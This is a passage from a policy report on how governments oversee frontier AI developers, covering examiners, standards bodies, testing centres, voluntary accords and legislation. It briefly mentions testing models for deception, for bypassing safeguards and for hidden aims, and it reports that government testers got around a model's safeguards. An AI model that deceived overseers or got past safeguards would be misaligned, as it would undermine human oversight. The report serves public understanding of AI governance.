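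The examiners would enforce a common hazard scale covering weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, with stronger safeguards required for riskier models. National laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would help write it, and the government would publish it within six months. One precedent is the Department of Energy's hazard categories for nuclear facilities, but those depend largely on how much radioactive material a building holds, which people can measure. Agencies would have to place AI models on the scale by testing them, despite the problems with such tests, and six months seems very short for that.

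Full access would have to include training runs in progress, security settings, unpublished test results and records of what AI agents do inside the company. Examiners would spend much of their time reading. Supervisors of large banks spend most of their time on the daily, weekly, monthly and quarterly reports the banks send them, according to *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies*. Some financial regulators also use software to search streams of data too large for people to read. AI examiners would probably need such software, and if they borrowed the company's own monitoring system, they might miss whatever the company missed.

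In September 2026, frontier AI companies voluntarily committed to giving outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, according to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House has since given developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends that evaluators start by examining how a company monitors its in-house agents, what it permits them to do, and whether its models have the aims their developers intended. The evaluators would work continuously, publish detailed reports at least every quarter and have a clear route for raising urgent concerns.

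Apollo wants embedded evaluators to try to verify or disprove a developer's specific safety claims. This would fit well with safety cases, which would give the evaluator a written argument to challenge. It would also partly address Cotra's complaint that companies do not make claims an auditor could check. Apollo warns that the arrangement may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies ignore their findings when deciding what to build.

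An invited evaluator also needs the company's permission, while an NRC inspector can enter a control room unannounced. A federal examiner with legal powers could read the kind of evidence that Anthropic removed from METR's public report and pass it to a regulator in confidence.

The examiners would need a rare mix of skills. Some would have to read training code and recognise a badly designed test, others would need to understand computer security, and biologists with security clearances would have to assess the biological risks. But the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, counts roughly five frontier developers, so a team of 20 for each would require only about 100 people, around the size of the GAO's technology assessment team.

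Keeping examiners independent may be harder than finding them. A qualified examiner could earn far more by joining the company they examine. The NRC moves its resident inspectors after at most seven years, but the November framework has no rules on rotating examiners or on which jobs they may take after they leave.

The framework also limits examiners to national security and keeps them out of business decisions. This boundary would be hard to maintain, because shortening safety tests before a release is both a business decision and a national security matter. Cost and safety were similarly linked in a decision at Davis-Besse.

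### A FINRA for frontier models

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (July 2026), Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis proposed that the United States create an AI standards body modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). Brokerage firms fund FINRA, which oversees them under the supervision of a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission.

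The body would choose benchmarks and classify any model that scored above certain levels as a frontier model, including foreign models and those with published weights. Developers would at first volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. The body would test for dangerous abilities in areas such as cybersecurity and biology, and for attempts to deceive people or bypass safeguards. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could offer it in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading companies.

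Hassabis would have the body write its first tests in consultation with the companies. Later it would develop its own tests and keep them secret, so that companies could not train their models to pass them. It would update the tests perhaps every quarter, much faster than the grid's standards body has usually managed.

Thirty days is a short time to examine a frontier model, and the proposal leaves open what would happen if the reviewers did not finish. The Institute for Security and Technology raises this problem about another plan, in which a federal centre would evaluate models before release but developers could go ahead if it missed a deadline. The strength of such a review depends on the centre's staff and equipment. Drug companies could also go ahead if the regulator missed its deadline under the 1938 law.

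Three days after Hassabis published his plan, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar one. Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, and two colleagues responded in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. They thought the FINRA model could be reasonable but set out five unresolved questions:

- **Independence:** can a body that lives on the industry's money resist the industry?
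- **National security:** who protects its findings, given that access to every company's unreleased models would make it a prime target for spies?
- **Legitimacy:** will allies accept an American industry-funded body, and will the public trust one that ignores jobs and privacy?
- **Access and talent:** will it have a right to examine models, and can it hire people who know how to test them?
- **Measurement:** what can a certificate mean when the science is unsettled and the system changes after the test?

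The industry's critics have good reason to worry about the last two, but the most specific proposals are about money. Hassabis thinks the body will need substantial funds, probably mostly from companies, to hire first-rate staff and pay for computing. Industry funding would also protect its budget from yearly arguments in Congress. NERC and INPO both depend on the companies they oversee, but both still have some power.

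Nguyen and colleagues counter with the example of credit-rating agencies, which were paid by the companies whose securities they rated. This arrangement damaged public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. FINRA's rules require its board to have more public members than industry members, but the public members may also have conflicts of interest.

The comparison with credit ratings fits competing private auditors better than a single compulsory body. A bank that disliked one agency's rating could try another, but a developer would have no alternative to a compulsory standards body. Much of the conflict of interest comes from letting a company choose who assesses it. Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes that government examiners do the main checks, supported by private firms that the government accredits. Developers could choose some of those firms but would also have to accept audits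 by firms that the government assigned.

Nguyen and colleagues would let companies pay for shared testing equipment, but not for defining what "safe" or "tested" means. That protects the most sensitive decisions, but someone else, most obviously Congress, would have to fund them.

Others object to giving the industry this role at all. In a letter to Senate leaders that September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and more than a dozen other groups asked for compulsory independent audits and binding standards set by government. They argued that technology companies had repeatedly shown they could not be trusted to write their own safety rules.

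Industry standards also work only if the industry knows what to write in them. The engineers who drafted the grid's cold-weather rules knew how to stop a pipe from freezing, and argued mostly about who should pay for it. AI engineers know how to restrict an agent's permissions or keep logs, so they could write useful standards on those subjects now. They do not yet know how to show that a model has no hidden aims. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) sets out a suitably modest plan by Britain's AI Security Institute to help companies develop good practice that could later become formal standards. The institute is not trying to impose requirements itself.

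As long as membership is voluntary, companies also need a reason to join. Hassabis expects them to value the prestige of being a recognised frontier developer. Kierans and colleagues suggest a more tangible incentive, a limit on what an AI company with a federal safety certificate would have to pay after an accident. They base it on the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which sets a similar limit for American nuclear operators. Many companies would probably want this protection, but victims or taxpayers would have to bear any costs above the limit.

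## What expertise and powers do AI regulators have now?

Plans for safety cases, federal examiners or an industry standards body all need someone who can check companies' claims and act on the results. Britain has built up expertise but has given its testers no legal powers. The European Union has legal powers but fewer people who test frontier models. The American testing centre has few such people and little legal power.

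That centre is part of the US Commerce Department. It recently changed its name from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its budget is $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News.

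| Body | Staff | Yearly budget | Can it demand evidence? | Can it stop a product? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain's AI Security Institute | Over 100 technical staff in 2025 | About $80 million | No | No |
| US testing centre (CAISSI) | Probably a few dozen at most | $10 million | No | No |
| EU AI Office | Over 125 in 2025, not all in enforcement | Part of the European Commission's budget | Yes | Yes, but only once it is on the market |
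| Cyberspace Administration of China | No public figure for AI | No public figure for AI | Yes | Yes, before a public launch |
| FDA drug centre | 4,888 in December 2025 | Over $2 billion for all work on human drugs | Yes | Yes |
| NRC | Roughly 2,300 | About $1 billion | Yes | Yes |

The FDA and the NRC do much more than the AI bodies. The FDA's drug centre also reviews generic drugs and follows up reports of side effects, and the NRC oversees the country's power reactors as well as hospitals and factories that use radioactive material. An AI regulator might have only about five frontier developers to oversee. Still, the American centre's $10 million is less than the FDA collects in fees for three full drug applications. If each employee cost $250,000 a year including overheads, that would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computing.

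### Testing with the companies' permission

Government researchers in Britain and the United States can test an unreleased model only if its developer agrees. In August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements to give the American centre, then known as the US AI Safety Institute, access to major models before and after release. That autumn American and British testers examined an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In most cases, the American team got around the safeguards it tested. Neither government could have used this result to stop the release.

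A company may be franker in voluntary testing because the testers can't punish it, much as nuclear plant managers are franker with INPO's visiting engineers. But the company also decides which version of the model the testers get, how long they have and whether they see the training records, and it can refuse testing altogether if it has something to hide.

Britain has tried harder than the United States to compete for staff. In 2025 its institute advertised technical jobs paying up to £145,000, about half of it a special allowance. Federal pay rules generally limit specialists at the American centre to a little under $200,000. Both are good salaries by government standards but far below what a leading AI company offers. The British institute also funds research into better tests, on a scale the American centre can hardly afford.

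### The American centre and the White House

The American centre hired a director in April this year and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of the centre's parent institute has been acting director since then.

In October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited the news site The Information. The three would answer to Michael Kratsios, who directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Six months earlier, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, had invited both men to help manage the centre. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that people at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House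 office.

Critics worry that political staff could alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others think the centre could gain influence, and perhaps money, by working closely with the president's advisers. Both could be right. A tiny office without a permanent head has trouble getting other agencies to listen, but the White House wants the United States to stay ahead in AI and may not welcome a bad test result.

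The centre has stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, which makes it harder for outsiders to see whether politics has influenced the findings. Members of Congress began asking why it stopped in August. ABC News contrasts this with car safety, where federal researchers crash new cars into walls and publish the data.

The Great American AI Act, a draft law from June, would have written the centre into statute and had the commerce secretary appoint its director, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). This would have made the centre harder to abolish but done less for its independence, because the secretary would still have chosen the director.

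### The EU AI Office

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, has had the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself and ask for access to the source code. It can also require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission can fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $100 billion in revenue, the limit would be $3 billion.

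A company doesn't need permission to launch a model in Europe. It must tell the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model meets the threshold for systemic risk, and then assess and reduce the risks itself. The Act largely exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, so the Office has less power over models that companies use only in-house. Developers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

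The Office pays its staff on EU scales and has hired many of its specialists on fixed-term contracts. Some of its units fund AI research or encourage businesses to use AI, so the Office both promotes and regulates the technology. Offshore oil regulators in Britain and America, and nuclear regulators in Japan, had the same conflict before their worst disasters. The British institute and the American centre also belong to departments that want the industry to grow. This conflict matters less while they can only run tests, but it would become serious if either gained the power to stop a release.

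### China's filing system

China comes closest to requiring approval before launch. Since August 2023, a company that wants to offer the Chinese public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion has had to assess the service's security and file the service with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. This is formally a filing, but in practice the regulator can keep a service off the market by not accepting it. By March 2025 the regulator had accepted 346 services.

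A technical standard from 2024 set numerical pass marks for companies' models. A company had to write at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk and put at least 1,000 of them to its model, and at least 90% of the answers had to be acceptable. The model also had to refuse at least 95% of a sample of 300 or more questions from a separate set that it should not answer. To discourage companies from making a model refuse everything, the standard limited refusals of harmless questions to 5%.

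This is more definite than anything in American or European law, and officials can apply it with little knowledge of machine learning. But the tests mostly measure whether a model produces content the government forbids, including political speech, so a model that is very good at breaking into computers could still pass. A model also passes if it refuses 285 of 300 questions, even though a single failure is enough for a determined user.

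Officials can also inspect a service, make the company explain its training data and algorithms, and order it to suspend the service. However, the 2023 rules exempt companies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China. The filing system therefore leaves internal use uncovered, as drug-style approval would.

### The executive order and the accord

The United States has two main voluntary arrangements, one for testing models before release and one for companies' own safety controls. President Trump signed the executive order behind the testing arrangement in early June 2026. Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, the House members who wrote the Great American AI Act, wrote in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the order calls for developers to voluntarily submit frontier models for a 30-day review.

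According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), a small group of national security agencies builds classified tests for the review, which measure how good a model is at cyberattacks and cyberdefence. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which specialises in electronic spying and computer security, sets the threshold and decides which models cross it. The government then asks the developer for up to 30 days' access before the model goes to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. A wider release would follow only after that.

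Computer security is a sensible place to start because the NSA already employs people who understand it. But the order's tests do not cover biological weapons or loss of control. The detailed testing framework that followed in August is unpublished, so outsiders cannot tell how hard the tests are or what happens when a model does badly.

The Federation objects that the same official sets the standard and applies it, and nobody outside can catch mistakes. It wants federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, to assess the models. These centres have secure buildings and suitable staff. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on AI companies for money, but they do depend on the Defense Department and would therefore be less independent of the government than of the companies.

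The FDA also combines the two roles, deciding what counts as good evidence for a drug and then judging whether a company has supplied it. But the FDA publishes its rules and explains its decisions, and a company that disagrees can go to court. When a threshold is classified, nobody outside the review can see the rule, read the reasons for a decision or challenge it in court. Some secrecy is unavoidable, because a published test of hacking ability could help attackers and let companies train their models to pass. Those reasons don't apply to the criteria for choosing trusted partners, which the Federation wants a civilian standards agency to publish.

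The second arrangement dates from a White House lunch on 29 September, where six companies signed an accord and Trump asked for "tremendous self-policing". A few days later he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to oversee AI policy, as CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026) reports. Its chair is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. He used to run the Securities and Exchange Commission, which supervises FINRA.

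The accord contained four commitments and no dates. On 3 December the White House published deadlines that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to, according to Stan (2026) in *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December*.

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | Set up its own team to keep watch on the safety of its models |
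| End of December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| End of December 2026 | Publish a dated plan for technical safety controls |
| End of January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards of its own for those controls |
| End of January 2027 | Try to convene a committee of independent board members, who would check compliance |

Four weeks is enough time to sign a contract with an auditor but not to audit a frontier developer, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The companies also choose their own auditors and write their own minimum standards. The accord would not require anyone to delay a model if an auditor found a serious problem. The deadlines are still an improvement on undated promises, because by January anyone can check whether each company has an auditor.

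### Do companies need approval in practice?

No American law requires a company to get government approval before releasing a frontier model. The executive order and the accord are both voluntary, and by November the administration had not explained how it would check that companies were keeping their promises. Models below the NSA's threshold do not go through the 30-day review.

Some observers nonetheless think approval has become necessary in practice. Hashim and colleagues remark that a new licensing bill would formalise what the Trump administration already does. Their remark is an aside in a news briefing, so it is weak evidence, but plausible. The government buys AI services and decides where Nvidia may sell its chips. A company that released a model over the NSA's objections would look reckless in court if somebody later used the model for an attack.

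The government may also have some legal means of blocking a dangerous model. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, says that a draft bill Anthropic circulated to lawmakers would arguably make this legally harder than it is now. Presidents have broad emergency and export-control powers, but it is far from clear that judges would let a president use them to stop an American company from releasing software at home.

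The six companies in the accord could therefore legally release a model against a firm government objection, but doing so would probably be unwise. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether this situation has ever arisen, because the tests are classified. Unlike a licence, an informal veto leaves a company with no written standard to meet and no decision to appeal, and leaves the public unable to know whether officials were lenient with a favoured firm.

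### Three bills in Congress

Congress could replace this arrangement with a law. Hashim and colleagues compare three bills that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up testing of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer | Senator Adam Schiff | Representative Lori Trahan |
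| Who tests | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations |
| Who can block a release | The commerce secretary | The regulator, by withholding approval | The government, if a model is dangerous |
| Binding federal safety standards | Yes | Models need a licence | No |
| When duties begin | Emergency orders almost at once, most other duties after 18 months | No date reported | No date reported |

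The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would have government staff test models before release and before a company used them in-house. Testing before in-house use would close a gap in most existing rules. The Act would also let the testing centre limit how fast a developer's models improve or how many resources go into developing them, and require people to oversee the work, which could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. Limits on inputs such as computing power would be fairly easy to check, but limits on the growth of capabilities would need a reliable measure of capability, which does not exist.

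The bill would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. This would combine liability with regulation, as Shavell generally recommends. The sponsors promise civil penalties and describe the bill as a minimum that states may exceed (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

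The bill's main weakness is the delay. If Congress passed it in June 2027, most of its duties would start in December 2028, and companies will have replaced their models several times by then. But a regulator with the centre's present budget could not do the work sooner. Employing 100 examiners at $250,000 each would cost $25 million a year, two and a half times the centre's entire budget. In the meantime, the commerce secretary would also find it hard to use the emergency powers well, because the evidence to justify an order would come from evaluators who had not yet started work.

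MONITOR is the closest to drug approval, because a company could not release an advanced model without a licence. Schiff introduced it after describing himself as "far from an expert" in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026). He had spent four years consulting experts and companies, and liked the idea of placing independent monitors inside the companies. His bill settles whether a company needs permission, which legislators have to decide, and leaves the testing to others.

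Under MONITOR and FRONTIER, private organisations would do that testing. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) considers whether government or private testers should do it under another plan. It suggests that with so few frontier developers, government testers could be faster and more independent than a private industry built from nothing. Private firms can pay higher salaries, and would probably be the better choice if there were fifty developers. In either case, the regulator needs enough experts of its own to recognise poor testing, which the offshore oil regulator lacked before Deepwater Horizon.

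FRONTIER began as part of the Great American AI Act. Obernolte, a Republican, and Trahan introduced it with four cosponsors on 23 July, seven weeks after publishing the larger draft, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. The Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* reports that this version would have required audits and transparency reports from large developers. Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version.

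An earlier proposal, a 2025 Senate bill, would have required the Department of Energy to approve advanced AI systems and kept them off the market until they met its safety criteria, according to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025). The department has laboratories and long experience with secret work, though it too promotes a technology, nuclear power, that another agency regulates.

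Unlike earlier proposals, none of the three bills would override stronger state laws. The June draft would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In September, John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a separate Senate bill that would also have overridden state laws, according to Stan's *A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports* (2026). The bill would have required developers to design their products to prevent catastrophes and let the government block unsafe models, subject to a challenge in federal court. The negotiators disagreed about who should test the models.

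None of these proposals is close to becoming law. House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Sponsors will have to reintroduce any that haven't passed when this Congress ends in early January. Only the SAFE AI Act has support from both parties, with one Republican backing it.

### California, New York and Illinois

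States have moved faster. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework, report on each new frontier model at release, and tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents within 15 days. They must also send the office regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from their in-house use of models. The law protects employees who report dangers. Companies can be fined up to $1 million per violation, but the state cannot block a model's release.

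*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, explains the reasoning behind California's law. The companies have much of the expertise, so the law trusts them to design their own precautions and makes them disclose the evidence. Government bodies then check the companies' claims, and legislators can use the findings to write better rules later. This is a reasonable way to deal with companies' private information when a legislature doesn't know which precautions to require. It resembles a British safety case, except that California has no inspectors whom the company must convince.

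Evidence on how well SB 53 works is still limited. The first public dispute came in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that the company's own framework seemed to require for models with strong hacking abilities. OpenAI denied breaking the law, saying that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards applied only to models that could also work on their own for long periods. The law turns what would have been a dispute over a voluntary promise into a potential legal violation, but the company still writes the promise and can benefit from vague wording.

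Incident reports should eventually provide better evidence. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly summary of them without naming companies. Ziosi and her co-authors think California still needs to make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents, strengthen independent testing, and prepare for AI that automates AI research. The field is also small. One of these authors has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, another has joined Anthropic, and a member of their advisory group has gone to OpenAI.

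New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that take effect at the start of 2027. New York's will apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, and could face a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation. New York is putting a new oversight office in its Department of Financial Services, which has long examined banks and insurers but has no experience testing AI models.

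Illinois goes further by requiring annual independent audits from 2028, the first state to do so, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. An auditor could check whether a company follows its published framework. But the audits will be more useful for commitments that an auditor can verify, such as limits on who may copy a model's weights, than for a broad promise to keep risks acceptable.

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes published safety frameworks as an emerging point of agreement between American states and other governments. One reason may be that they require little expertise from the government. A state official can confirm that a framework exists and that a report arrived within 72 hours, but judging the framework's quality takes a kind of staff that no state has needed before.

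### Which gaps do these measures fill?

Most of the measures try to get private information out of companies. They differ mainly in who receives it.

| Measure | Kind of missing knowledge it mainly addresses | Who learns something |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order's 30-day review | Private information about hacking ability | Officials with security clearances |
| Six-company accord | Private information | Auditors, and anyone the companies let them tell |
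| State laws | Private information, and some lack of familiarity | State officials and, in part, the public |
| SAFE AI Act | Private information, and some shared uncertainty | Government evaluators |
| MONITOR and FRONTIER | Private information | Verification organisations and the regulator |
| EU AI Office's powers | Private information | The European Commission |
| China's filing system | Private information about what a chatbot will say | The internet regulator |
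| Britain's AI Security Institute | Shared uncertainty, and private information by consent | Ministers and readers of its research |

The uncertainty that companies and regulators share gets much less attention. An auditor hired by a company today will have the same unreliable tests for hidden aims in AI models as the company has. Licensing could make companies pay for better tests, as the 1962 drug law did with drug makers, but only if the regulator refused to accept weak evidence. Britain's institute works on the problem directly because it has the money for research. The American centre could do the same with a comparable budget.

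Current measures do the least about lack of familiarity, even though it is the easiest problem to fix. Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies told Senate leaders in September that neither the public nor lawmakers had "any meaningful insight into what these models can do". Published frameworks and incident summaries should help a little, at least for legislators whose staff have time to read them. The federal review will not help much because its test results are classified. Members of Congress can see them because of their office, but most of the staff who would normally read and explain them have no security clearance.
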